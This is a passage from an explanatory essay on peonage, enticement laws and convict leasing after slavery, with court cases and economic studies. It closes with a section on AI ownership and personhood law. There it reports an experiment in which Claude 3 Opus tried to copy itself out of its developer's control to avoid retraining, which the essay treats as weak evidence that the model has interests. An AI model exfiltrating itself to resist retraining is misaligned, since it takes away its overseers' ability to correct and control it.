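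Holmes also argued that obtaining money by lying about one's intentions is fraud, a kind of theft. In his view, when a man takes an advance and soon leaves without repaying it or giving a reason, his conduct is some evidence that he never meant to stay, and a jury should be allowed to hear it and draw that conclusion if it seems right. He thought the majority's decision might also hurt the workers it was meant to protect, because employers who could do nothing about a broken promise would offer worse terms.

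This last point has force. The Riverside Company advanced Bailey $15 with no security except his promise. If such promises became worthless, some employers would stop making advances, and families without food in January would suffer for it.

But damages and jail differ more than Holmes allowed. Had the company sued Bailey and won, he would have owed the same $13.75 and could have gone to work for someone else the next day. Instead, he went into custody because he could not pay the fine. Though a fine is just a somewhat larger bill than damages for anyone with money, a farm hand on $12 a month faced hard labour, and he would stay in a job he hated to avoid it. Holmes's reasoning would also let a state enforce any labour contract by imprisonment, including a forty-year one.

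His point about fraud is sound in principle, but Bailey's conduct doesn't look much like fraud. Bailey worked for more than a month, at $10.75 a month in cash, before he left. A man planning to steal $15 would hardly do several weeks of farm work first. The law treated his departure as proof that he had planned the fraud in December.

### Georgia keeps its law for another thirty years

Georgia's legislature passed its own version of the law in August 1903, during the Alabama peonage trials. The statute classed a worker who took an advance and did not mean to earn it as a "common cheat and swindler", and the same presumption applied. In 1912 the state's supreme court decided that *Bailey* did not affect Georgia, reasoning that a Georgia defendant could explain his intentions to the jury in an unsworn statement, while an Alabama defendant could not explain them at all.

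The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this distinction three decades later in *Taylor v. Georgia* (1942). R. L. Hardie had advanced $19.50 to a Black labourer named Taylor, who was to work it off at $1.25 a day, a little under 16 days' work. Hardie, the only prosecution witness, testified that Taylor neither worked nor repaid him, and that Taylor had said he was sick but did not look it. Taylor told the jury that he had never made the agreement or received the money, but they convicted him.

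Justice James Byrnes held that the presumption, though it looked like a rule of evidence, was a ban on quitting. He reasoned that breaking a contract later, "however capricious or reprehensible", does not show that someone meant to break it when he signed. The Alabama rule on testimony had only made a bad law harsher. The federal government filed a memorandum supporting Taylor, and the argument began on 15 December 1941, three days after Biddle's circular.

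| | Bailey | Taylor | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Alabama | Georgia | Florida |
| Supreme Court decision | 1911 | 1942 | 1944 |
| Advance | $15 | $19.50 | $5 |
| Agreed pay | $12 a month | $1.25 a day | Not stated |
| Sentence | $30 or 20 days, plus 116 days for costs | Not stated | $100 or 60 days |
| Chance to explain his intentions | None, unless he had told someone | Unsworn statement | Could testify, but pleaded guilty |

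### Florida and the right to change employers

Florida's legislators had more direct warning. They created a labour-fraud offence in 1891 and replaced it in 1907 with a near copy of Alabama's law. After *Bailey* they repealed that law, and in 1913 they passed a version without the presumption. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the new version too. The legislature restored the presumption in 1919 and re-enacted the law in 1941 and again in June 1943, more than a year after *Taylor*.

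By then officers had arrested James Pollock, a Black labourer who could not read and who owed a company $5. On the day of his arrest, 5 January 1943, he pleaded guilty without a lawyer before a county judge, who fined him $100. He could not pay, so he was sent to jail for 60 days. A circuit judge released him, but the Florida Supreme Court ordered him back, and he had to post a $500 bond to take the case further.

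Florida's lawyers did not defend the presumption but argued that it had played no part in the case, because a man who pleads guilty has no trial at which it could be used. Without it, they said, the law was only a lawful ban on fraud. Justice Stanley Reed, joined by the chief justice, agreed in dissent. He wrote that nothing in the record showed that the presumption had frightened Pollock into his plea, and that Pollock might have had no defence. He added that fear of punishment is supposed to deter crime.

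Jackson, writing for seven justices, replied that Florida had re-enacted a clause it could not use in any contested trial. He could see no purpose for the clause except to discourage workers from contesting the charge. The state already had general laws against fraud that covered sums as small as $5, but only judges with legal training could try those cases.

Reed was right that the record was thin, but the best evidence against his view is Pollock's own petition, which Florida never contradicted. Pollock admitted owing money to a former employer and quitting without paying, which he thought was the crime. Although he had misread the statute's first section, his description almost exactly matched the law's effect in practice.

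Jackson reasoned that a worker's main defence against long hours, low pay or ill-treatment is that he can leave to work for somebody else. If the law holds him to the job, Jackson wrote, "there is no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" harsh conditions. An employer has much less reason to treat workers well if he can have them arrested for leaving. Other workers suffer too, because they must compete with people who cannot leave. Jackson concluded that no state may make quitting work any part of a crime.

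This rule is broader than the one in *Bailey*, where Hughes had objected to the presumption. Evidence from Maine shows why it needed to be. In 1907 that state's lumber companies got a law against workers who took advances and left with intent to defraud, and it contained no presumption. Labour agents in Boston recruited men, many of them immigrants, by telling them the camps were near a town, but the men sometimes had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. When they left, rural justices of the peace convicted them without asking about intent. One justice, a lawyer, told investigators that the accused had to prove his innocence "beyond a reasonable doubt". The jail at Dover filled up. Some employers paid a man's fine and costs and took him back to the woods, as criminal sureties did in Alabama.

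The federal Immigration Commission reported all this in 1910 and called Maine's system of peonage probably the most complete in the country. It found likely cases in every state except Oklahoma and Connecticut. Jackson used the report to argue that peonage was "neither sectional nor racial". That claim fits poorly with his own description of the cases before the Court, which all came from Florida or a neighbouring state. In each, the worker was a poor Black man who could not read. But the Maine camps show that such a law could also trap white immigrants, and that local courts could supply a presumption the legislature had left out.

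Since 1951 some legal scholars have treated Jackson's sentence about power and incentive as a general test. Pope argues that the test would protect the rights to organise and strike, because in many jobs workers gain little leverage from being free to move to another employer with the same conditions. No court has adopted the test.

### Pressure without a sheriff

In *Bailey*, *Taylor* and *Pollock*, the threat of criminal prosecution kept people at work. Federal prosecutors later faced employers who used other means. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a family had two men with intellectual disabilities working on their Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, eventually without pay. The government argued that the family had broken the men's will by isolating them and controlling their lives, so that they believed they had no choice.

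The Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude, in the federal criminal statutes, means work compelled by physical force, legal coercion, or the threat of either. It noted that in every case where it had previously found such servitude, the worker had faced a legal penalty for stopping. It feared that a wider definition would let juries convict parents who made a grown child work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection. A victim's disability still mattered, because a threat that one person would dismiss might compel another, much as Jones had told his grand jury in 1903. The Court allowed the family a new trial.

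Congress responded with the Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000, which made it a crime to obtain labour by threatening the worker or anyone else with "serious harm", whether physical or not. In 2004 a federal appeals court wrote that Congress had expressly intended to counter *Kozminski*, and it approved a jury instruction that allowed conviction for non-physical coercion. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment on other grounds. Under the 2000 statute, prosecutors no longer need to prove a debt, a beating or a warrant. The scope of the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude still depends on how courts interpret it.

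### What an employer could still do after 1911

*Bailey* removed only the threat of prosecution for leaving with a debt unpaid. Alonzo Bailey still owed the Riverside Company its money, and an employer could still sue or enforce a crop lien. Real fraud also remained a crime. Jackson's example was a man who hires himself out to several employers for the same months and takes an advance from each.

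A state that could not punish a worker for quitting could still convict him of something else and force him to work as punishment. Vagrancy was the obvious charge, because police could bring it against a worker who still had no job a few weeks after leaving his employer. Enticement laws also remained, and they made it harder to change jobs because a new employer risked a fine for hiring the worker.

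Some employers held workers by private force, without any statute. Ten years after the decision, John S. Williams was still holding men on his Georgia plantation, relying on guards and the likelihood that the local sheriff would not interfere. Often an employer needed only to mention the sheriff, because workers believed that quitting while in debt was a crime. Pollock still believed this in 1943, 32 years after the Supreme Court had ruled that it could not be one.

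How much the decision helped is disputed. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in an encyclopedia article on the peonage cases that it made a measurable difference. Planters had first tried to hold wages down by agreeing not to hire one another's workers, but the agreements kept collapsing because each planter gained by offering a little more, so they turned to the state. Somin reasons that without the state's help, competition among planters would raise wages. He reports that peonage complaints fell after *Bailey*, that several states repealed their laws or stopped enforcing them, and that hundreds of thousands of Black Southerners later changed employers or moved north. He also accepts that better schooling, cheaper travel and new jobs in the North may have mattered more.

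Pope stresses the states that defied or evaded the ruling, and Georgia and Florida support his point. In any case, a fall in complaints could mean either that fewer employers were holding people or that fewer people thought it worth writing to Washington after so many letters had gone unanswered.

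## What the statistical studies measure

Because complaints to Washington are a poor guide to how common forced labour was, economists and sociologists have looked for the effects of coercion in how often workers moved, what they earned and who went to prison. Southern states changed their labour laws at different times, so researchers can compare workers under a new law with similar workers who were not under it. This is a good way to measure what one change in the law did, but it misses the effects of anything the states had in common, such as vagrancy arrests or the threat of violence.

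### Fines for enticement

Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, studied the fines in enticement laws, which punished employers for hiring workers under contract to someone else. Every former Confederate state except Tennessee made this a crime again after the Civil War. Naidu chose these laws because white landowners used them against each other. A sheriff could apply a vagrancy law as he pleased, and a $100 fine was as bad as a $1,000 fine for a Black defendant who could pay neither. Planters could usually pay, so the size of an enticement fine mattered to them.

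In Naidu's model, a planter looking for a sharecropper makes offers to people without knowing who is already under contract. An offer is worth making only if:

chance the worker is free × gain from hiring him > chance he is under contract × fine

Suppose a new sharecropper is worth $40 to a planter, and the fine for recruiting a worker who is under contract is $126, about the average maximum in the data. An offer is then profitable on average if the chance that the worker is under contract is below 24 per cent. If the fine doubles, the chance has to be below 14 per cent. Planters therefore make fewer offers when fines are high. Workers change employers less often, their employers have less need to raise their pay, and they take longer to move up from sharecropping to renting a farm.

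A planter could break the law unknowingly by hiring a worker who was under contract to someone else. In 1885 Dan Ellington left his Alabama employer four months before his contract ended and went to work for William Tarpley. Tarpley said he had not known about the contract, but the state supreme court upheld his conviction. In a 1923 Arkansas case, a court convicted a plantation company even though it had paid a sharecropper's previous employers for the right to hire him. After John Bridges quit a job near Wake Forest, North Carolina, in a dispute over wages in 1911, his old employer threatened to take each new employer to court for hiring him.

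Most records of such prosecutions are still in county courthouses, and Naidu found only 17 that reached a state's highest court between 1875 and 1930. The laws could still have affected hiring, since employers who feared a fine would not have hired the worker. Naidu looked for the laws' effects in three kinds of data.

| Data | Who it covers | Estimated effect of a 10 per cent higher fine |
|---|---|---|
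| Work histories from Jefferson County, Arkansas | 172 Black men, for years between 1890 and 1937 | A sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year falls by about half a percentage point, from an average of 17 per cent |
| State farm wages | 11 former Confederate states, from the withdrawal of federal troops to 1930 | Daily pay falls by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent |
| The 1940 census | Between 4,400 and 4,900 Black men who had worked on farms | Pay after ten more years of work is about 0.6 per cent lower |

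These effects are much smaller than the ones people usually quote from the study. According to Naidu's published abstract, a $13 (10 per cent) rise in the fine cut the probability that a Black sharecropper moved by 12 per cent, daily wages by 1 cent (0.1 per cent) and the returns to experience by 0.6 per cent a year. But the estimated fall in the probability of moving, half a percentage point from 17 per cent, is a fall of about 3 per cent. The average daily wage was 83 cents, so 1 cent is more than 1 per cent of it, and the estimates imply a loss of only about a tenth of a cent. The figure for experience seems to be per decade rather than per year, because the regression measures age in units of ten years.

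A large change in the fine would still have had a nontrivial effect. Naidu estimates that doubling the maximum fine from $126 to $252 would have cut a sharecropper's annual chance of moving from 17 to 12 per cent and lowered the daily wage by up to a cent. Changes of that size are realistic, since fines varied widely between states and over time. Arkansas's law allowed anything from $25 to $500, and the new employer also owed the old one whatever the worker had received in advances.

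The Arkansas work histories are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them. They come from a 1937 government survey of farmers, who recalled where they had worked each year and on what terms. Anyone who had left for Chicago or died by 1937 is missing, and some of the men were recalling moves from more than forty years earlier. Naidu compared sharecroppers, who signed yearly contracts, with other farmers in the same year, and each man with himself in other years, which removes many possible errors. But the state's maximum fine changed only twice, and anything else that made sharecroppers stay put after either change would look like an effect of the fine. His margins of error allow for similarities between each man's years, but not for all sharecroppers facing the same fine at the same time, so the result is less certain than it looks. In a check that should have found no effect, he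 got an estimate about half as large as the main one, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The wage data cover many more places. Wages fell in the year when a state raised its fine and not before, as one would expect if the fine caused the fall. Fees for emigrant agents did not rise at the same time, so legislators were apparently not tightening every labour law at once. However, Naidu had actual wage figures for only 242 of the 445 state-year combinations and estimated the rest from neighbouring years. The wages are also those of day labourers of both races, while the fines mostly protected contracts with sharecroppers. The fines probably had a larger effect on sharecroppers' own earnings.

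### Contracts signed in front of a Bureau agent

*The Terms of Freedom* (Li, Nyarko and Sanga, 2023) tests whether federal supervision improved freed people's contracts. It uses about 8,000 contracts from Freedmen's Bureau files, covering more than 60,000 people, mostly in Mississippi and western Tennessee. Some planters signed up workers in front of a Bureau agent, normally on a printed form. Others wrote their own contracts and mailed them to the Bureau, which approved almost all of them. The study compares the two groups of contracts, allowing for date, place and kind of worker.

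Having an agent present made almost no difference to pay, but it did get workers better conditions, such as decent quarters, medical care, fixed hours and some protection for their wages. Much of this came from the printed form, because agents left more than 90 per cent of its standard terms unchanged. Agents differed so much that some left workers worse off than they would have been without one.

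Li and colleagues call their draft "preliminary and very incomplete", so the results may change. Planters who went to the Bureau's office may already have been better employers, or may have wanted the government's help in holding their workers, and comparing contracts cannot fully separate these differences from the agent's influence. The contracts also do not show whether workers got the doctor they were promised. Still, the finding about pay makes sense, because an agent could insist on a clause but could do little about what planters in the county were willing to pay.

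### Emigrant agents

The Georgia tax on recruiters that the Supreme Court upheld in *Williams v. Fears* was meant to keep Black workers in the state. *Was the African American Great Migration Delayed by Outlawing Emigrant Agents?* (Prentice, Kónya and Prentice, 2018) tests whether such laws did so. Court rulings made a comparison possible by striking down some of the laws. Georgia kept its 1876 law, but Alabama's supreme court struck down that state's 1877 law in 1882. South Carolina and North Carolina both passed laws in 1891, and North Carolina's court struck its law down two years later.

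The sample consists of men whom IPUMS, a research project that publishes census data, had matched from one census to another by name, age, race and birthplace. The table gives the share of Black men who moved to a different state.

| State | Emigrant-agent law after 1880 | 1870–1880 | 1880–1900 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Throughout | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Alabama | Until 1882 | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
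| South Carolina | From 1891 | 4% | 11% | +7 points |
| North Carolina | 1891–1893 | 9% | 24% | +15 points |

Migration grew 8 points more in Georgia than in Alabama, although it should have grown less if the laws worked. It grew 8 points less in South Carolina than in North Carolina, as expected. After allowing for age, family size, literacy and occupation, growth was 7 points higher in Georgia than in Alabama and 6 points lower in South Carolina than in North Carolina, and neither difference was statistically significant.

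These comparisons don't show that the laws had no effect. Each rests on fewer than 600 Black men, and the margin of error on each estimate is about 10 percentage points either way. In South Carolina, where 11 per cent of the men left, the data are consistent with a law that halved migration or one that had no effect. The records of the 1890 census no longer exist, so the later period also includes eleven years before South Carolina passed its law.

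The historians cited by Prentice and colleagues also disagree. David Bernstein thinks the laws made leaving more expensive, while Robert Higgs thinks they mostly drove agents underground. Workers could also learn about jobs from letters, newspapers, or their own scouts, as when one group in Alabama sent a member to look at Kansas. And agents helped people who never left. After Robert "Peg Leg" Williams had recruited heavily in North Carolina, some of the workers who remained broke their contracts and demanded more. A study of who crossed a state line cannot measure that effect, which may have cost planters more than the departures did.

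### Prison labour and free workers

Convict labour also affected workers who were never arrested. Poyker (2019), in *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System*, used federal surveys of prisons and convict camps from 1886 to 1940 to estimate how much competition each American county faced from prison-made goods. The estimate was high for a county if its factories made the same goods as prisons that were close enough to ship there cheaply.

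Governments often put prisons in poor counties where wages were already low, so a simple comparison of counties would mislead. Poyker therefore used the size and location of prisons that states had built before they introduced convict labour in the 1870s and 1880s. Once the convict-labour laws passed, wardens of these prisons had to find work for the prisoners they already held, so nearby counties faced new competition for reasons unrelated to local wages. The method fails if the old prisons affected wages in some other way, but he found no link between them and wage growth before the laws.

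Manufacturing wages grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly in a county with high exposure to prison labour (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th). Over twenty years that makes a gap of about 8 per cent. Women's wages fell almost four times as much as men's, because many prisons made clothes and shoes. Employers in the exposed industries bought more machinery and took out more patents.

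This is a national study of factory goods, but most leased convicts in the South dug coal, built railways or worked in fields and forests, so the estimate is weak evidence about Alabama's mines. *Convicts and Comrades* (Sezer 2024), a conference draft, covers Southern counties between 1886 and 1905. It found that a 10 per cent increase in the share of convict labour led to 9.5 per cent more union assemblies and 16 per cent more strikes. The miners' attacks on the stockades at Coal Creek were part of this pattern. Wage growth slowed in counties without unions, but did not clearly change in counties with them.

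Sezer uses the same federal surveys as Poyker and uses old prisons in a similar way, so her results do not independently confirm Poyker's. She also has fewer places to compare because the South had built few prisons before the war. Both studies found that convict labour slowed the growth of free workers' wages, and Sezer also found that employers' gross profits rose where convict labour grew. Before abolition, slave owners' white neighbours had also competed with unpaid labour, so leasing brought back part of the old economy for people who had never been slaves.

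### What road gangs saved

When states stopped leasing prisoners, counties often put them to work on roads, and officials claimed that this saved taxpayers money. In *Bad Men, Good Roads, Jim Crow*, Bodenhorn (2023) checked the claim against South Carolina's highway reports for 1921 to 1924, which list the cost per mile of maintaining 317 stretches of road and whether convicts, paid workers or both did the work.

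In 1915, feeding, clothing, guarding and otherwise keeping a convict cost 55 cents a day, while a low-paid cotton mill worker earned about $1.25. But using convicts didn't make road maintenance much cheaper. Bodenhorn estimated that on stretches of about 35 miles, paid crews cost $237 a mile and convicts $247, while on stretches of about 48 miles, paid crews cost $311 and convicts $286. He concluded that counties could save a little by using convicts on long stretches, where one camp could serve many miles of road.

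Even that small saving is doubtful. In Bodenhorn's regressions, the cost per mile falls for both kinds of crew until well past 48 miles, but the dollar figures rise between 35 and 48 miles. The reports also leave out the number of workers, so nobody can tell whether convicts worked slowly or the gangs were large. It is fairly safe to say the costs were close, and the state prison board's 1919 description of the gangs as "both inefficient and unduly expensive" now looks exaggerated.

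Bodenhorn suggests that if road gangs saved so little, counties may have wanted them for deterrence or retribution. Race clearly mattered as well. From 1915 to 1920 South Carolina's courts sentenced 8,089 Black men and 1,251 white men to road work, and in 1920, 27 of the 42 counties with a gang had no white convicts on it. Bodenhorn reports that after a 1912 law sent most convicts to the gangs, conviction rates rose from 73 to 83 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 78 per cent for white ones. Jurors may have convicted more readily when the county would get the labour, but he warns that the kinds of cases may have changed too.

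### Who went to prison in Georgia

Fifteen years after the Civil War, Georgia imprisoned Black people at more than 12 times the rate for white people. Muller, in *Freedom and Convict Leasing*, found that Black people's risk of imprisonment was lower in the cotton belt, where most slaves had lived, than elsewhere in the state. If convict leasing replaced slavery as a way of getting Black people to work, one would expect the risk to be highest in the cotton belt.

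Black men were more likely to go to prison for property crimes in towns and in counties where Black families had acquired a good deal of land. Muller argues that cotton planters who had already rebuilt a dependent workforce had little reason to hand their workers over to the state. As Sezer summarises the study, convicts worked mainly for industrial companies, so a planter whose field hand went to prison usually lost him to a mine or railway. In *Exclusion and exploitation*, Muller notes a similar pattern for much of the twentieth century, when the Black imprisonment rate was lower in the South than in the North, and lowest of all in the cotton belt.

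A planter might use the threat of prison to keep a worker, but he gained nothing if a court carried it out, unless he could act as surety, paying the man's fine and taking him back to work. Leasing mostly supplied mines, railways and camps that had trouble finding free workers. It also gave local white people a way to punish Black people who had escaped dependence on a planter. We cannot tell from Muller's evidence how often this was the motive. Towns have more police and more shops to steal from, and property crime might have been higher there for ordinary reasons. That explanation works less well for rural counties with many Black landowners. Sezer adds that other research on Black imprisonment in the South points the other way.

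### Competition or coercion

Historians and economists have long argued over how free Southern workers were. In *Competition and Coercion* (1977), Robert Higgs stressed that employers competed for Black workers, who could improve their position by moving. William Cohen accepted part of this in *At Freedom's Edge* (1991), documenting laws meant to hold workers in place but also a great deal of movement despite them. Pete Daniel's *The Shadow of Slavery* and Blackmon's work describe a South in which planters and sheriffs used force widely and the federal government rarely stopped them. Before any of these books appeared, W. E. B. Du Bois had called the South "simply an armed camp for intimidating black folk", while the economic historian Gavin Wright wrote in 1986 that it "was not a prison".

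There is solid evidence that employers competed for workers. A 1914 report on Georgia farming described planters who lost their entire workforce overnight to someone offering better pay. The Arkansas men in Naidu's data moved in about one year out of six, which most could not have done if landlords had been holding them for years at a time. Wright found that farm wages in different Southern states were closer to each other than to wages in the North, as expected if workers could move within the region. Brinkley describes another part of the economists' case, Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch's argument that freed families worked fewer hours than they had as slaves and sent fewer members to the fields.

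But some of this evidence also fits coercion. Similar wages across the South could mean that planters everywhere were holding pay down. If Muller is right, low imprisonment in the cotton belt reflected planters' firm control of their workers. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie have argued that planters kept workers by offering them credit, medical care, help with legal fees and protection from violence. This was a form of competition, but the offer of protection kept workers only because they had violence to fear. A worker who could choose between two such landlords was freer than a slave, but he had good reason not to leave both, because he would lose that protection.

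Naidu's results count against the extreme version of either view. A higher fine for competing for another planter's croppers would have changed nothing if planters could already hold every worker by force, or if the laws had no effect in practice. Most likely, workers did move for better terms and the law made this harder. Naidu measured only the effect of a higher fine, however. There is no Southern state without enticement laws, vagrancy laws or lynching to compare with the others, so their combined effect is unknown and could be much larger.

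Northern wages had been higher for decades before large numbers of Black Southerners began to leave in the 1910s, but this delay does not by itself show that something was holding them in the South. Northern employers preferred white immigrants. Prentice and colleagues cite an estimate by William Collins that European immigration kept about 100,000 Black migrants out of New York state between 1900 and 1910, when only about 40,000 came. A sharecropper who stayed in Georgia in 1905 may have been free to leave but had few better places to go.

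### How many people were peons?

Nobody has a reliable count of peons. Peonage was a federal crime, so employers had no reason to record it. Census takers recorded a man's occupation but not whether he could quit, so peons cannot be told apart from other farm labourers in the census.

Averages can't reveal peonage either. Suppose that landlords were holding one sharecropper in every hundred and that the rest moved in 17 per cent of years. The overall rate would be 16.8 per cent, too small a difference for a study of this kind to detect. Among 172 men, one in a hundred is fewer than two people. Yet across the South it would have been a large number, and the fear of joining them could have kept many others where they were. Statistics can therefore test the claim that most workers could not move, which looks false, but not the claim that a small share lived in something close to slavery. The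 letters, trials and investigations remain the better evidence for that.

Blackmon's estimate of hundreds of thousands of forced workers includes convicts, who are easier to count than people held for debt. South Carolina's courts sentenced about 1,560 people a year to road gangs in the late 1910s. Ten states sentencing people at that rate for twenty years would reach about 310,000, although this counts repeat offenders more than once and these prisoners worked for counties rather than companies. Convict labour alone could plausibly account for Blackmon's estimate, so it is little help in estimating how many people employers held for debt.

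### Which powers of ownership came back

The table compares five of the substitutes with the powers slave owners had held. "Fully" means someone could use the power much as an owner had, for as long as the arrangement lasted. "In part" means a court, a time limit or the worker's own rights restricted that power.

Some entries are judgement calls. The Black Codes column follows the wording of Mississippi's laws of 1865, which had little time to operate. The peonage column describes what employers did, not what the law allowed. For leasing, the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *The New South and the New Slavery* reports that Georgia gave companies "complete control" over prisoners under contracts of one to twenty years. Alabama's rules were stricter, and some of its prisoners earned money for mining extra coal. None of the five gave an employer a lifetime claim on a worker.

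The harshest arrangements covered the fewest people. Convict leasing came closest to ownership, but only a small fraction of Black workers were leased convicts at any one time. Enticement laws, which gave employers almost none of an owner's powers, applied to nearly every sharecropper under contract in the states that had them.

| Power | Black Codes | Convict leasing | Criminal surety | Debt peonage | Enticement laws |
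|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel work | In part, for employers, until the contract ended | Fully, for lessees, until the sentence ended | In part, for the surety, until the worker had paid off the fine and costs | Fully, for employers with guards or a helpful sheriff | Not at all |
| Keep the product | In part, for employers, who kept the wages of workers who quit | Fully, for lessees, who paid rent to the government | In part, for the surety, who credited low wages against the debt | In part, for employers, who kept the accounts | In part, for employers in general, through slightly lower wages |
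| Sell or hire out | In part, for counties, which hired out people who could not pay fines | In part, for governments and for lessees who subleased | Not at all without the worker's consent | In part, for officers and employers who traded workers illegally | Not at all |
| Recapture | In part, for employers, unless the worker had left for good cause | Fully, for governments and lessees, until the sentence ended | In part, for the surety, through a new arrest, until 1914 | In part, for employers, by force or with a sheriff's help | Not at all |
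| Punish | In part, for courts, at an employer's request | Fully in practice, for wardens, many of whom took lessees' money | In part, for courts, at the surety's request | Fully in practice, for employers, though illegally | Not at all, since the courts fined the rival employer |
| Hold the children | In part, for masters of apprentices, with former owners first in line | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all as a rule, though some employers took children | Not at all |

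## Who owns an AI system, and what recognising it as a person would change

Employers needed substitutes for slave ownership after 1865 because the law no longer let them own workers, whereas AI companies need none while AI systems are property. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever legislators and judges have decided the question, they have classed AI systems as objects, which hold no rights or duties. Some lawyers and philosophers want the law to treat future systems as persons. If they succeed, companies may look for substitutes for ownership, as employers did after 1865.

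Companies own their AI systems, so their leaders have legal backing to make essentially all the decisions about those systems, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They can sell access to a system, retrain it or delete it. Companies may also be liable for what their systems do, since courts normally trace harm done by an object to a person, such as the maker of a faulty product or the owner of a dog. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025).

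People disagree about whether any AI system has interests that its owner could harm. Kalantry thinks current systems have none, because they are not sentient. Alexander and Caviola (2026) cite two researchers, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who believe AI systems might be conscious or might become so. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues from behaviour rather than consciousness. She cites a 2024 experiment with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a plan to retrain it.

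The experiment shows that a model can act as if it wants to protect its goals. But the researchers set up a situation that gave the model the opportunity to do so, and a model trained on human writing has read many stories about characters who want to survive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that anything matters to the model itself, whereas nobody could honestly have doubted that things mattered to enslaved people.

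### What a developer controls

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or change it. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually keeps the weights secret and lets customers use the model over the internet.

| Means of control | What the developer can do with it | Legal basis |
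|---|---|---|
| Possession of the weights | Run, copy, retrain or delete the model | Mostly trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a business keeps confidential |
| Copyright | Stop others copying its program code | A property right in works with a human author; whether it covers weights is unsettled |
| Terms of service | Set rules for customers and cut off those who break them | Contract, which binds only the customers who agreed |
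| Control of the computers | Start, stop and limit the model | Ownership of the machines, or a rental contract with a company that owns them |

The law treats only some of a developer's control over an AI system as ownership. The developer may own its machines and the copyright in its code as ordinary property, but its claim to the weights is weaker. Trade-secret law does not stop a competitor from independently training a similar model, and the protection ends once the secret is public. Copyright may not protect the weights, because a training process sets them rather than a human author.

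The people who control an AI model may not be the people with legal rights to it. A thief who copies the weights can do nearly everything the developer can, without any right to do so. A developer that publishes its weights may keep its legal rights but can no longer shut the model down, because other people have copies. A slaveholder's title applied to one person, but thousands of copies of a model can run at once, so it is not obvious what someone would own, seize or free.

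If a legislature recognised an AI system as a person, this would first cast doubt on the developer's claim to own it. The developer would still have the weights on its computers, and its contracts with customers and data centres would still be in force, unless the law dealt with them too.

### Orcas and the Thirteenth Amendment

As courts now read it, the Thirteenth Amendment would not protect an AI system. In 2011 the animal-rights group PETA and several individuals sued SeaWorld in the names of five orcas, arguing that the company was holding them in slavery. A federal judge in San Diego dismissed the case in *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), ruling that the amendment applies only to humans.

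The judge relied on the ordinary meaning of "slavery" and "involuntary servitude", which had always referred to persons, and on the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873. There the Supreme Court had written that the word "involuntary" "can only apply to human beings". He also relied on the punishment exception, which had given Southern states a defence for leasing prisoners. He reasoned that only persons can be convicted of crimes, so an amendment with an exception for convicted criminals must be about persons and does not cover orcas.

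There is an argument that a digital mind could still qualify. In 1873 a judge could only have been thinking of humans and animals, so the sentence about human beings may describe the cases the Court could imagine rather than set a rule about biology. On this argument, a court should look for the abilities that separate humans from orcas, and protect an AI system if:

- it understands that its labour is its own to give or refuse, and can knowingly agree to work;
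- it can understand and obey a court's order to work as a punishment;
- a court could in practice enforce that order.

An orca fails the first two conditions, while a sufficiently capable AI system might meet all three. A New York case described in Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) gives this reasoning some support. Lawyers asked for a writ of habeas corpus for two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. An appeals court refused, largely because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. An AI system that could do both would not fail for that reason.

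However, the three conditions do not explain whom the amendment protects now. A newborn meets none of them, yet nobody may enslave a newborn. Judges who follow *Tilikum* would probably say that being human is enough, and that no set of abilities can replace it.

Making an AI system a legal person might not stop others from owning it. A corporation is a legal person, yet its shareholders can own and sell it without violating the Thirteenth Amendment. To get the amendment's protection, an AI system would probably need to be a person in the same sense as a human being.

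### State bans on AI personhood

By September 2026, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had pre-emptively banned AI personhood, and legislators had introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to Alexander and Caviola. Idaho passed the first ban in 2022, in a law that also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Utah's 2024 law also covers land, weather and plants.

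Newer bills deal with AI specifically. Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent AI systems from being "spouses, officers, property holders, employees, or employers", its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told WVXU in *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). It would also declare that they have no consciousness. Claggett, who chairs the committee that handles Ohio's AI bills, said after the November 2026 election that none of the committee's eight bills, including one to prevent AI marriage, was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

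Supporters of the bans give two main reasons. One is that rights belong to human beings. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". The other is that companies could use AI personhood to avoid responsibility. Cody Maynard, who proposed a ban in Oklahoma in January 2026, gave the example of a company blaming a self-driving car's software for a crash. He thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026)).

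Kalantry develops the second reason. If an AI system were a separate person, as a corporation is, someone it injured might be able to sue only the system, not the company behind it. Supporters of personhood reply that the law could require the system to carry insurance or hold money of its own. But if a developer gave its system $1 million and the system caused $20 million of harm, the victims would recover 5 per cent. Courts can sometimes make a corporation's owners pay its debts, but rarely do.

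This is the best practical argument for the bans, but it only works against forms of personhood that replace the developer's liability. Employees are persons, and courts routinely make employers pay for harm that employees do at work. A legislature could make AI developers liable on the same principle.

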